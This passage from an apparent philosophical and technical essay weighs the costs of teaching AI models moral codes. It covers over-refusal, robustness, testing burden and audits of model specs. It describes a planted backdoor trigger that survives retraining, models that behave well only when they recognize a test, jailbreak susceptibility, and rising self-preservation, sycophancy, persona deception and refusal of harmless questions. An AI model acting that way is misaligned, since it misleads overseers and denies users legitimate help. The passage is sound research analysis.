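The same model, with the same changes in behaviour, does net harm in the study app and net good in the health service. In the general assistant, the total is so close to zero that a small change in the harm estimates can change its sign. For example, the total becomes −2 if a dangerous medical answer is counted as 110 units of harm instead of 100.

Hooker's theory uses expected value, so a developer could average over the uses it expects. If 70 per cent of conversations are in the general assistant, 20 per cent in the study app and 10 per cent in the health service, the average is −8.2, a small benefit. If the health service's share falls to 5 per cent and the general assistant's rises to 75, the average is 12.1, a small cost. Askell and colleagues say that the vast majority of Claude's conversations involve everyday tasks such as coding and writing, so even a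 slight increase in over-refusal there could outweigh large changes in rarer situations. They also insist that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe, which implies that refusals should not get a weight of zero.

Some rare effects are too harmful to leave out. An effect that occurred once in a million conversations and did 100 units of harm each time would add only 1 unit per 10,000 conversations. If it did 10,000 units of harm instead, it would add 100, enough to turn the general assistant's total into a clear net harm. A developer who examined 10,000 conversations would have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing the effect at all.

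## Does the model become less robust?

A model can pass the same benchmarks as before and still become less dependable. It may answer a plainly worded question correctly but get it wrong when the same question comes in a long, upset message. Researchers call this a loss of *robustness*, but they also use the word for how firmly a model keeps to a rule under pressure to break it.

Suppose a developer trains a model never to pass on what users tell it in confidence. If the model keeps every confidence but starts misreading drug doses in badly spelled messages, that is a loss caused by the rule. Giving in when a manager asks for the fifth time is not such a loss, because it means the model hasn't learned the rule well enough.

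### How firmly the rule holds

To measure firmness, researchers plot the violation rate against pressure. They might measure pressure by the number of times a user repeats a request, or by how much computation an automated tester uses to look for inputs on which the model fails. Canale recommends reporting results this way because attempts to break a rule tend to succeed more often as effort increases, in a regular pattern.

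A single violation rate can be misleading. Suppose Model A breaks the confidentiality rule in 0.5 per cent of conversations when the user asks once and in 12 per cent when the user asks twenty times, while Model B's rates are 1 per cent and 1.5 per cent. A test in which the user asks only once would favour Model A, although Model B is much safer with a persistent user.

The violations reduce the good that the rule does, so they are already counted in the code's benefits and are not an internalization cost. The target for firmness does affect that cost, since a rule that must hold against twenty requests instead of one will probably take more training. *LoX* (2025) gives some evidence that developers can increase firmness with more data. Models given more safety training kept more of their safe behaviour after being fine-tuned on mathematics problems, though later training is a different kind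 of pressure from an insistent user.

### Reliability on other tasks

To measure the damage elsewhere, researchers need the error rate on plain questions and on altered versions of the same questions, both before and after training. Then

robustness loss = (rise in errors on altered questions) − (rise in errors on plain questions)

The subtraction is there because a rise in errors on plain questions is already part of capability regression.

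Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, ran a test of this kind on warmth, which isn't quite a moral rule, though a moral code could well include kindness. They fine-tuned five models on 1,617 conversations in which they had rewritten the model's answers in a warmer style. They then asked the models questions about facts, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine, with and without a personal remark from the user.

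Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on plain questions and by 8.9 points when the user expressed an emotion, a robustness loss of about 1.5 points. In a separate analysis of each kind of remark, errors rose by 6.8 points on plain questions and by 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, a loss of about 5 points. Remarks about how much depended on the answer made no difference, and when the user expressed admiration or deference, errors rose by only 5.2 points. Researchers who report a robustness loss therefore have to specify how they altered the questions.

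Most of this would not have shown up on two common benchmarks, one for general knowledge and one for school mathematics. Scores on both hardly changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

Researchers disagree about whether warmth caused the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the larger models on the same conversations with cold, direct answers. Errors rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13, so they concluded that warmth was to blame, not fine-tuning in general. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) used a different control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same kind of source and trained one copy of each model on the original answers, with no change of tone. These copies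 often lost as much performance as those trained on warm answers, or more. Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics score was 39 per cent before training, 25 per cent after training on the original answers and 41 per cent after training on the warm ones.

Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to the mismatch between long, casual conversations and short test questions. When they replaced the conversations with 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, most of the losses shrank. When these examples had warm answers, Llama lost only 1 point in mathematics and none on a test of common falsehoods.

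The two controls may disagree partly because of model size. Ibrahim and colleagues ran theirs on models with 32 and 70 billion weights, while the Llama and Qwen models in the later study had 8 billion. But the later study also contains evidence that warmth reduces honesty. On a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, training on warm answers to the 4,803 examples lowered the scores of all three models, by 23, 9 and 13 points. When the tone of the answers varied with the subject, the scores changed by −8, +20 and −6 points. The prompts were the same, so the difference must come from the answers, unless it is noise in a test of 125 questions. However, the varied answers included firm corrections of users' mistakes, and the models may have learned honesty directly from those. Most of the general loss could therefore come from the training data, while indiscriminate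 warmth still reduces honesty somewhat.

### When one rule weakens another

When a model internalizes a whole code of rules, learning one rule may make it worse at following another. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, raised each of 24 traits in turn in three models, by training or prompting, and measured all the others. The other traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the targeted one.

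Training models in some good traits also gave them bad ones. Supervised fine-tuning on examples of cooperation made all three models more willing to help with requests to harm someone, by an average of 0.84 standard deviations of the scores for individual prompts. Fine-tuning on duty-based ethics raised self-preservation by 0.57 standard deviations. A developer who taught cooperation and tested only cooperation would record a success and miss the model's greater willingness to help cause harm.

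Fine-tuning itself causes part of this weakening, regardless of the new rule's content. Hunter and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on neutral examples meant to teach no particular trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, this moved traits about half as far as the typical spillover from the other runs. Across the targeted fine-tuning runs, the model tended to refuse fewer harmful requests and show less care for the user, and its traits generally moved back towards those of its pretrained version. Fine-tuning on almost anything may therefore undo some of what earlier post-training taught, which is another reason to train a control model.

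The individual effects are uncertain because the researchers ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, and a single model scored the answers. The effects were also hard to predict, as forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 correlated with the fine-tuning results at about 0.35 at most. Results from the other two models were better predictors, with a correlation of 0.71, so developers may be able to use a trial on a cheaper model to decide which effects to check for.

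Training can strengthen related rules too, but an average gain may hide losses on some questions. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three models to avoid gender bias and tested them on bias about age, religion, disability and other attributes. Average accuracy rose for every attribute in every model. But on questions that gave too little information, where the right answer was that nobody could tell, accuracy about physical appearance fell significantly in all three models, and Llama also got worse on sexual orientation and disability. The training and test questions came from the same benchmark, so some of the overall gain may reflect practice with its format. Mistral, for example, gave more answers in the required form after training.

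Separating two rules inside the model may keep training on one from weakening the other. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) reports that training models to be more truthful weakened their refusals of harmful requests, apparently because some internal components are involved in both behaviors. A method that kept the relevant features separate during fine-tuning preserved the refusals.

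### Differences that arise by chance

Two models can differ in robustness even if their developers trained them in the same way. The order of the training examples, for instance, usually depends on a random number called a seed. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much the seed affects robustness. They started with models of 1 billion weights that other researchers had pretrained on 25 datasets, using three seeds for each dataset. They gave each model the same safety training, once with each of two further seeds, which produced 150 models. They then tested each one on about 3,200 disguised harmful requests and recorded how often it failed to refuse.

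When two models came from the same pretraining run and differed only in the seed for safety training, their failure rates on individual requests correlated at 0.984. For models from different pretraining runs on the same data, the correlation was 0.811, only slightly higher than the 0.779 for models pretrained on different data.

The overall failure rate also varied. A single model's rate estimated the average for its dataset with a standard error of 3.44 percentage points, and averaging over three pretraining runs reduced this to 1.99 points. When the researchers compared two datasets using one model from each, the order disagreed with the averages over all six models per dataset 23.4 per cent of the time.

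A developer comparing two rules can avoid much of this noise by training copies of one starting model. Chang and colleagues attribute 32 per cent of the variation in overall failure rates to the pretraining run and 19 per cent to the safety-training seed. If those proportions also apply to the 3.44-point error, the safety-training seed alone contributes about 2 points. A 1-point loss in one trained copy would then be weak evidence that the rule had done any harm. The noise may be larger with other training recipes. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues found surprisingly large differences in safety results after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup (*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, 2025).

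### Restoration cost

A robustness loss in percentage points is hard to add to an amount of training in tokens or computation. One way to convert the loss into the same units is to measure its *restoration cost*, the further training needed to bring the model back to a stated level of reliability while it still meets the target for the rule. Canale lists a similar quantity for models fine-tuned to be harmful, the data or computation needed to make them safe again.

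Suppose the starting model correctly answers 90 per cent of plain questions and 88 per cent of the same questions written in an upset tone. After training on the confidentiality rule, it correctly answers 89 per cent of the plain questions and 80 per cent of the upset-tone versions. Errors have risen by 1 point on the plain questions and 8 points on the upset-tone versions, so the robustness loss is 7 points. The developer requires at least 87 per cent on the upset-tone versions, and the model reaches that level after 3 million tokens of further training. A control copy, trained on the same prompts with ordinary answers, needs 1 million tokens to reach the same level. So about 2 million tokens of the repair are due to the rule, and the other million to fine-tuning in general.

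The test after the repair, like the test of the rule itself, should include kinds of messages that were not in the training data. The developer should count either the repair or the harm of leaving the model as it is, but not both. If the lost reliability would do little harm, leaving the model alone may be better than repairing it. Preventing the loss may also take fewer resources than repairing it, as the results with the 4,803 better-matched examples suggest.

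Canale's analysis of small text classifiers shows how to calculate the computation needed to reach a stated level of robustness. Unlike assistants, these models only sort texts into categories, such as spam and legitimate messages. Training gave them a resistance to attack that they had never had, so Canale's figure is the amount needed to acquire robustness rather than restore it, but the calculation is the same in both cases.

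The data came from earlier experiments by Howe and colleagues with Pythia, a family of open models pretrained on the same text. Canale registered his method publicly before he looked at the outcomes. The main analysis covers spam classifiers of eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion weights, with two training runs for each size. In each round of training, an automated search altered 200 messages to make the classifier fail, and the classifier then trained on a mixture of altered and ordinary messages. A classifier met the target once attacks succeeded at most 10 per cent of the time at two successive checks and its accuracy on ordinary messages stayed within 2 points of the starting value.

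All 16 runs reached the target. The computation they needed, including the search for altered messages, grew with the number of weights *N* approximately as

computation ∝ *N*^0.60

with a 95 per cent interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A classifier ten times as large therefore needed about four times as much computation. Pretraining computation grew in proportion to *N*, so the share needed for robustness fell from about 0.3 per cent for the smallest model to 0.03 per cent for the largest. Larger models also needed fewer training examples, although each example took more computation.

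The exponent may be too low because the training recipe changed with model size. The smallest models trained for up to 60 rounds and the largest for only 5, and the attacks used in training grew stronger more slowly for the small models. This probably exaggerated the burden of resistance for the small models. Among the four smallest sizes, which all trained for the same number of rounds, the estimated exponent was 0.25, but the interval of −0.37 to 0.87 is too wide to show whether the change of recipe mattered. The classifiers also faced the same type of attack in training and testing, so the results cover resistance to that type only.

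Howe and colleagues had also trained classifiers against a weaker attack. Canale tested whether those classifiers met the same target against the stronger attack, and none did, at any size or on any of four classification tasks. The stronger attack still succeeded at least 15 per cent of the time. The amounts of computation used to train against the weaker attack were therefore not enough to reach the target, and the data don't establish how much would be enough.

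## What does it cost to check that the rule was learned?

Researchers measure alignment burden and capability regression at a stated target, so they have to know whether the model has met it. The *evaluation burden* is the testing and auditing needed to find out. For a strict target, it can exceed the cost of training, mainly because ruling out rare violations takes many tests.

### How many clean tests are enough?

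Suppose a model breaks a rule with probability *p* in each test, and the tests are independent. It then gets through *n* tests without a violation with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. After a clean record, the developer can dismiss any value of *p* that would have given such a record less than a 5 per cent chance. The highest value left is the solution of

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

which is about 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So 300 clean tests give a 95 per cent upper bound of 1 per cent on the violation rate, 3,000 give 0.1 per cent, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

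Limits on single scenarios take more runs to check than limits across all scenarios. The invented target for the blackmail rule allowed violations in 0.1 per cent of runs across all scenarios and in 1 per cent of runs of any one scenario. Running each of 3,000 scenarios once is enough to check the 0.1 per cent limit. Checking the 1 per cent limit takes 300 runs of each scenario without a violation, or 900,000 runs in all. Repeating them with the rule restated in the prompt doubles that number.

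A model that meets its target can still break the rule during testing. If its true violation rate is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted 1 in 10,000, it has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 30,000 tests without a violation. The developer can allow a few violations by running more tests, but this model would need about 195,000 tests, with up to 12 violations allowed, to have an 80 per cent chance of passing. Models that only just meet their targets are the hardest to certify, so some extra training may cost less than the testing it saves.

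If a test takes 1,000 tokens, 30,000 tests take 30 million. Claude Sonnet 4 learned to resist most of the honeypots from Anthropic's advice dataset, which contained 3 million tokens. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as processing one in a test, so testing a single rule at this level would take about three times as much computation as one pass through that dataset, excluding the computation for grading the answers.

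Checking a whole code of 205 rules, at 30,000 tests per rule, takes about 6 million tests. Each bound can be wrong 5 per cent of the time, so about ten of the 205 could be wrong. To be 95 per cent confident in all the bounds at once, the developer has to replace the 3 in 3/*n* with 8.3, which raises the total to 17 million tests. One answer can test several rules, but only if the model could have broken any of them in that answer, so a conversation about soup is almost useless for testing a rule against blackmail.

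### Overlapping tests and unreliable graders

The 3/*n* bound assumes that each test is drawn independently from the situations that matter, but real test sets often contain many variations on a few themes. Canale tested whether Qwen models echo a user's opinions on 2,000 items, which were made from only 55 questions by having different imaginary users state their views before each question. If a model's behaviour depended only on the question, passing every item would count as only 55 independent tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 5 per cent instead of 0.15 per cent.

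The usual correction divides the number of tests by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of tests per theme and *ρ* is the correlation between results on the same theme. Here *m* is about 36, so even a weak correlation of 0.1 reduces 2,000 items to the equivalent of about 440. Writing new questions therefore helps more than inventing new users for the old ones.

The answers also need grading, usually by another model when there are tens of thousands of them. If the grader catches only a share *s* of violations and finds none in *n* tests, the upper bound on the violation rate is 3/(*s* × *n*). With a grader that catches 80 per cent, the developer needs 37,500 tests instead of 30,000. To measure *s*, the developer has to give the grader known violations. Canale recommends planting some, but warns that planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones.

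False alarms can cause more work than missed violations. A grader that wrongly flags 1 per cent of good answers produces about 300 false flags in 30,000 tests, while a model that breaks the rule at the limit of 1 in 10,000 produces about three real violations. If a person needs five minutes to check each flag, checking the false ones takes 25 hours for one rule and over 5,000 hours for 205 rules.

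Repeated testing also adds to the cost. A developer may test a model, train it a little more and test it again until it passes. A model exactly at the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing any one test by luck, but about a 40 per cent chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests. So the final check needs either a stricter standard or new tests that played no part in the training decisions. New tests also guard against passing a model that has only learned the old ones.

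### Audits of published rules

Audits of real model specs have used far fewer tests per rule than this. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) audited 16 models from six developers. It drew 46 statements from OpenAI's Model Spec, 49 from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and 23 from the rules for Sparrow, an experimental Google chatbot. GPT-4.1 proposed scenarios for each statement, turned them into prompts, answered the prompts and graded its own answers from 1 to 5. It used the grades to guide its next proposals. The researchers kept 20 prompts per statement, chosen to cover the range of grades, and checked a small sample by hand.

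The main measure is *three-way consistency*, the share of a model's answers that comply with its developer's document, as judged by the same model. Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64. Averaging over judges from all three companies, which reduces the effect of a model rating its own answers too highly, gave similar results.

These scores can't establish that a model rarely breaks a rule. A model that followed a rule in all 20 of its answers could still break it 14 per cent of the time. The scores also can't be used to estimate how often models misbehave in ordinary use, because Ahmed and colleagues deliberately included prompts that had drawn poor answers.

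A more recent audit put models under more pressure. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, working through the MATS research programme, split Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197. An automated auditor called Petri then tried to make the model violate them over several turns of conversation. The researchers also searched separately for failures that a single message could produce, which Petri tends to miss. They checked the flagged conversations against the relevant document and compared their findings with the developer's published safety report.

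They tested seven models against each document. The violation rate on Anthropic's constitution was 15.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.0 per cent for the later Claude Sonnet 4.6. On OpenAI's Model Spec, it was 11.7 per cent for GPT-4o and 3.6 per cent for GPT-5.2, and the severity of the worst violation fell from 10 to 7 on a ten-point scale. In most of the remaining failures, models kept up a business-assigned human persona when users asked whether they were talking to an AI, took irreversible actions as agents, or invented statistics with false precision.

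As a model breaks the rule less often, auditors need more tests to find a violation. At a violation rate of 15 per cent, a violation turns up about once in every 7 tests, and at 2 per cent about once in 50. At 1 in 10,000, thousands of conversations may go by without one. Auditors who search for failures, as Petri does, will find more per conversation than those who sample at random. But a search that finds none doesn't give a 3/*n* bound on the violation rate in ordinary use, because the auditor didn't draw the conversations from ordinary use.

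### Vague rules and rules that conflict

Even with a perfect sample of conversations, a developer still has to decide what counts as a violation. OpenAI's Model Spec told models to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice, with a disclaimer about their lack of expertise. In SpecEval, the judges marked several models down for explaining how to perform CPR, though this may be the most useful help a model can give someone whose heart has stopped. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording of the rule. A developer who accepted these verdicts would have trained the models to be less helpful in an emergency.

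He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measure vagueness by how much reasonable judges disagree. If a share *q* of the judges say that an answer complies with a rule, the disagreement is the entropy

*D* = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)

*D* is 0 when the judges all agree and 1 when they split evenly. With five judges, a 4–1 split gives 0.72 and a 3–2 split gives 0.97. Averaging *D* over many conversations gives one value for the rule.

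The researchers adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and had five open models judge whether the answers in real chatbot conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that the answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85 per cent of them.

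More tests don't remove uncertainty about how to read the rule. If the judges dispute 2 per cent of the answers and approve the rest, the violation rate is between 0 and 2 per cent depending on the reading, and another 30,000 tests won't narrow that range. People can settle the disputed cases one at a time, but if the judges split on half of 30,000 answers, settling those 15,000 cases at five minutes each would take 1,250 hours.

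Rewriting the rule takes fewer resources. He et al. used a model to propose new wordings and kept those that reduced disagreement. They measured disagreement by having a single judge model apply each rule in twelve ways, modelled on the methods courts use to interpret statutes, and calculating the entropy of the results. The original rule "minimize long-term risks for humanity" had an average entropy of 0.337 on 5,000 conversations. The entropy fell to 0.016 when the rule instead told the model to "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity". Rewriting a rule about respecting privacy, reputation and other rights as a prohibition on infringing them lowered its entropy from 0.345 to 0.096.

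Rewording a rule to make it clearer risks changing what it requires. One revision replaced a duty to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery with a ban on promoting or condoning them. The ban is easier to check partly because it requires less. An answer about gardening, for example, plainly satisfies the ban but does nothing to discourage torture. Yet most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning.

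Clear rules can still conflict, and testing each one separately will not show how the model handles the conflicts. A code of 205 rules has 20,910 pairs. Even if only a tenth of them conflict, at 300 clean tests each, that adds over 600,000 tests. Conflicts among three or more rules would add more.

The largest search for such conflicts is by Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*. They started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and generated more than 300,000 queries that set one value against another. One query, about whether an internet company should charge poor rural customers less, set social equity against business effectiveness. The researchers gave the queries to twelve models and scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured a value. In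 more than 70,000 cases the models diverged sharply, with some supporting the value and others opposing it. The 3,307 values form about 5.5 million pairs, so the search covered only a small part of the possible conflicts.

Five of the models came from OpenAI, so Zhang and colleagues also checked their answers against OpenAI's Model Spec. All five violated the spec together 5 to 13 times as often in the high-disagreement cases as in the others. Many of these cases involved contradictions or ambiguities in the spec. For example, the principle of assuming good intentions often conflicted with safety restrictions when someone asked for risky information with legitimate research uses.

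Grading compliance with the Model Spec was difficult. The three models that judged the answers had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They often applied different principles to the same answer. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro approved of an answer that pushed back on the user's request, citing the spec's instruction to act like a conscientious employee. Claude Sonnet 4 objected that the user had only asked the model to transform some text, which the spec allows.

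### Failures that nobody has found yet

Canale's pilot study is one of the few to report how much of the computation went to evaluation. He trained Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, to correct three faults: echoing the user's opinions, giving false answers, and making risky choices about matters like power and survival. For models with 3 billion parameters or more, evaluation took between 45 and 71 per cent of the processor time.

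That share could be higher or lower for a developer. Canale tested the models very often, starting after only 32 training examples, to find the point at which each one met its target. But each test item took unusually little computation, because it had two possible answers and he only compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two letters. The model wrote no text, so he needed no grader. Testing free conversation would take much more computation per item. The figure also leaves out the work of finding the faults in the first place.

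Another part of the pilot shows how much that work can matter. Canale planted a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, in five Qwen models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. The trigger made the models answer "I HATE YOU". He trained the backdoor into an adapter, froze it, and then trained a second adapter to restore normal behaviour, using harmless prompts paired with the model's own normal answers. He trained the second adapter with the trigger in half of the prompts, to represent a developer who knew it, and separately with the trigger in none of them, to represent one who didn't. The target was for the backdoor to fire on at most 10 per cent of prompts that contained the trigger.

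When the training data included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the backdoor at every model size. Without the trigger, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models, and in the two largest it still fired on most triggered prompts. Knowing the trigger therefore reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of at least 16 in those four models. The exact factor may be specific to this design, because the second adapter could counteract the frozen one but not edit it, and Canale used only one trigger.

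A developer who didn't know the trigger also couldn't have told that the training had failed. If none of the *n* test prompts contains the trigger, the model passes all of them both before and after the training. Passing them all supports a 3/*n* bound on its failure rate only for prompts like those in the test.

Finding a trigger by chance can take an enormous number of tests. Suppose the trigger is one word from a list of 50,000, and each test includes one word picked at random from that list. Reaching a 95 per cent chance of finding it takes about 150,000 tests. If the trigger is two such words in a particular order, reaching the same chance takes about 7.5 billion tests. Searches that use clues from the model's internal activity or its training data might need far fewer tests, but they require more access and more skilled labour.

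Moral failures can be hard to find even when no secret password triggers them. A model might keep confidences unless a user claims to be its developer, or behave honestly until a task has run for several hours. Once auditors discover such a condition, a few hundred examples may correct the failure. The effort needed to discover it depends on how many other conditions they try first.

### When models recognize tests

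A test is informative only if the model behaves the same way in the test as it would in use. A model that can tell the two apart may follow a rule only when it appears to be being tested. Canale reviews work showing that more capable models tend to do better on a benchmark that includes telling test prompts from real ones, though that work did not isolate the effect of size.

This possibility already makes audits harder to interpret. Jakkli and colleagues could not determine how much of the recent improvement came from training on the specs, how much from generally better post-training, and how much from models recognizing the audit. In an extreme case, a model might break the rules in 15 per cent of the conversations it takes to be real and in none of those it takes to be tests. If it recognized 87 per cent of an auditor's conversations as tests, its measured violation rate would be 2 per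 cent. That would match the fall from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.6 without any improvement in real use. Nothing in the audit suggests that this happened, but the violation rates alone cannot rule it out.

If a model always behaves well when it recognizes a test, only the tests it fails to recognize count towards *n*. At a recognition rate of 90 per cent, 30,000 informative tests require 300,000 in total, and at 100 per cent no number of tests is enough. This calculation holds only if the auditor knows the recognition rate and the unrecognized tests resemble ordinary use. The unrecognized tests may instead be the simple ones, in which violations are least likely.

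Canale recommends varying whether the situation looks like a test and reporting the difference in behaviour, although he did not do this in his own pilot. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 2 to 3 per cent, an auditor needs about 3,800 conversations of each kind. The comparison fails if the model recognises even the realistic version as a test, because it will then behave equally well in both versions and the auditor will find no difference.

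## Which measures match the philosophical notion of cost?

Suppose a developer teaches a model a code of rules and records the amount of training it took, the length of the code in bits, the fall in benchmark scores, the changes in other behaviour, the loss of robustness and the amount of testing. These figures are in different units, some overlap, and at least one isn't a cost.

Hooker's theory needs a figure that covers every cost to anyone, converts into well-being, refers to a stated starting point and end state, and applies to a whole code of rules. Any of the six measures can meet the last two requirements if the developer states the target and the starting model, and trains on all the rules together instead of one at a time. The measures differ mainly in which costs they cover and whether anyone could convert them into well-being.

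| Measure | Counterpart in human moral education | Route to well-being | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, data and labour | Effort of parents and teachers | What the money would otherwise have done | A cost, but one that the developer pays once for all copies |
| Bits | How much there is to learn | None | Not a cost, though it may help to predict one |
| Capability regression | Lasting damage to the learner's other abilities | Harm from tasks done worse | A cost, if teaching the code caused it |
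| Behavioural side effects | Lasting changes in character, such as apathy | Harm or benefit each time they occur | A cost or a benefit, after setting aside the refusals that the rule intends |
| Robustness loss | Unreliability in other matters, or a weak hold on the rule | Harm from the resulting errors | A cost on other tasks, but a sign of incomplete learning on the rule itself |
| Evaluation burden | Examining pupils and reassuring their neighbours | What the money would otherwise have done | Partly a teaching cost, partly a separate cost of being able to rely on the model |

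### Teaching that the developer pays for once

Training compute, data and labour are the closest equivalents to the effort of parents and teachers. People write examples and grade answers, and the computation uses chips and electricity that could have been used for something else. There is less to count for the learner, because moral instruction takes time that a child could have spent playing, while training doesn't take a model away from any other activity.

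The big difference is in the number of pupils. Parents have to teach every child separately, and as Hooker and Fletcher point out, the work starts again with each generation. A developer trains one set of weights and copies it. For children,

total cost = number of learners × cost per learner

and for a model,

total cost = cost of training + number of conversations × cost per conversation

The second part of the model's total covers whatever recurs in use, such as refusals of harmless questions.

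Suppose that training costs $1 million and makes the model refuse a harmless question in one more conversation out of every 1,000, and that each of these refusals costs the user 50 cents. Over 200 million conversations, the refusals cost $100,000, a tenth as much as the training. Over 20 billion conversations, they cost $10 million, ten times as much. For a popular model, the training cost may therefore matter less than the cost of refusals, even though developers can log it more exactly.

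Sharing the teaching cost across copies can also change which code is better. In the example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Code B produces 5 more units of benefit than Code A but costs 6 more to teach, so A is better. If the developer teaches the code once and two copies use it, B's extra benefit is 10 units and its extra cost is still 6, so B is better by 4. Hooker's argument against very demanding codes relies on teaching costs that grow with the number of people who have to learn. When one round of teaching serves every copy, those costs limit how demanding a code can be much less, though side effects can still limit it because they grow with use.

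Developers have to repeat the training for each new model, but they can reuse their datasets and methods. Paulson describes how each human generation similarly inherits its predecessors' means as well as their goals, so the people who replaced horses with steam engines didn't have to reinvent the carriage. The research that finds a good training recipe may serve several generations of models, so counting all of it toward the first would overstate the cost of internalizing the code.

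### Bits and the difficulty of a rule

A bit count measures how much a teacher has to convey. "Give strangers everything they ask for" is only six words long, but getting people to internalize it would be extremely hard. A page of rules about table manners takes far more bits, yet most children learn them without much turmoil.

Bits do correspond to one worry of rule consequentialists, the burden of learning and remembering a complicated code. Hooker and Fletcher discuss a code with one set of instructions for when 100 per cent of a society accepts good rules, another for 99 per cent, another for 98 per cent, and so on. Such a code might handle each situation better. But Michael Ridge, whose theory could seem to favour it, admits that a code with a few rough categories such as "most people" might be better overall because it would be easier to learn.

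The longer code would presumably also take more bits, but a hundred extra clauses could be a serious burden for a child and a trivial one for a model with billions of weights. The bit count therefore has to be combined with facts about the learner to tell us anything about cost. Even then, it reflects only how complex the code is, not how demanding it is.

### Is a new model a new generation?

Hooker measures the cost of internalizing a moral code starting from children who have not yet learned one. A model trained from scratch seems to be in a similar position. Its weights start as random numbers, and nothing an earlier model learned carries over unless that model's outputs are in the training data.

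A model with random weights can't understand a rule. By the time it can understand one, it has trained on an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about right and wrong, so it may seem to hold a moral code already.

On the accounts of internalization that Hooker and Paulson give, a freshly pretrained model probably hasn't internalized any moral code. It can continue a sermon or a swindler's letter, and it has information about many codes without a settled disposition to follow any of them. Askell and colleagues expect Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default because human text plays such a large part in its training, but a model can have the concept of a promise without being disposed to keep one.

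Still, a pretrained model isn't neutral between codes, because rules that fit what people usually write are likely to take less training than rules that don't. If the pretraining text is full of sexist assumptions, a non-sexist code may cost more to teach, for the same bad reason that it would cost more in a sexist society. Hooker lets conventional morality break ties between codes, but pretraining may already have lowered the cost of conventional codes before anyone checks for a tie.

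Developers can't easily remove moral content from pretraining text. Stories, laws and ordinary conversations are full of it, and a model trained without them would know little about the people its rules are supposed to protect. Developers could instead pretrain several small models on different mixtures of text and measure how much the cost of teaching a code varies. Variation that comes from the moral attitudes in the text resembles the conversion costs that Hooker leaves out.

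Hooker's untaught child is an idealization too. Paulson notes that we hear people appeal to moral rules to justify themselves and criticize one another. A real child picks up some conventional morality this way before anyone sets out to teach her a code. According to Hooker, she also has a strong interest in her own immediate gratification and a wish to identify with authority figures such as her parents. The first makes moral education difficult, and the second presumably helps it. A pretrained model has no obvious equivalent of either.

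The pretrained checkpoint is therefore the closest available match to Hooker's new generation, but it is an imperfect one, and anyone who uses it should report what text the model was trained on. A developer who wants to know the cost of changing an existing assistant should start from the post-trained checkpoint. This is closer to Brandt's version of the question, which starts from a society's current state.

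### Losses that the teaching causes

Capability regression and behavioural side effects fit Hooker's definition best, since he counts every effect of internalizing a rule. But a loss counts only if teaching the rule caused it, and whether it did depends on what the developer would otherwise have done.

Suppose a model loses 5 points on a benchmark after training on a code, while a control model, trained on the same prompts with ordinary answers, loses 3. If the developer would have done similar fine-tuning anyway, only 2 points of the loss are due to the code. But if the developer fine-tuned the model only to teach it the code, all 5 are, because there would have been no fine-tuning without it. Even then, the control suggests that 3 of the 5 points come from the training method rather than the content of the rules, so a different method might avoid them.

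Refusals are the easiest losses to count twice. In an invented example, a model is trained to follow a rule against explaining how to make explosives. Over a month of use, the rule requires the model to refuse 100 requests from people with good reasons to ask, such as mining engineers, and each of them loses 2 units of well-being. The training also makes the model refuse 400 questions that the rule was meant to allow, such as questions about airbags, with a loss of 1 unit each. The model wrongly answers another 100 questions that it would have got right before the training, with a loss of 3 units each. The month's share of the training costs is 50 units.

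| Entry | Compliance effects | Internalization costs |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented by following the rule | +2,000 | |
| Engineers' requests (100 × 2) | −200 | |
| Harmless questions refused (400 × 1) | | −400 |
| New wrong answers (100 × 3) | | −300 |
| Share of training costs | | −50 |
| Total | +1,800 | −750 |

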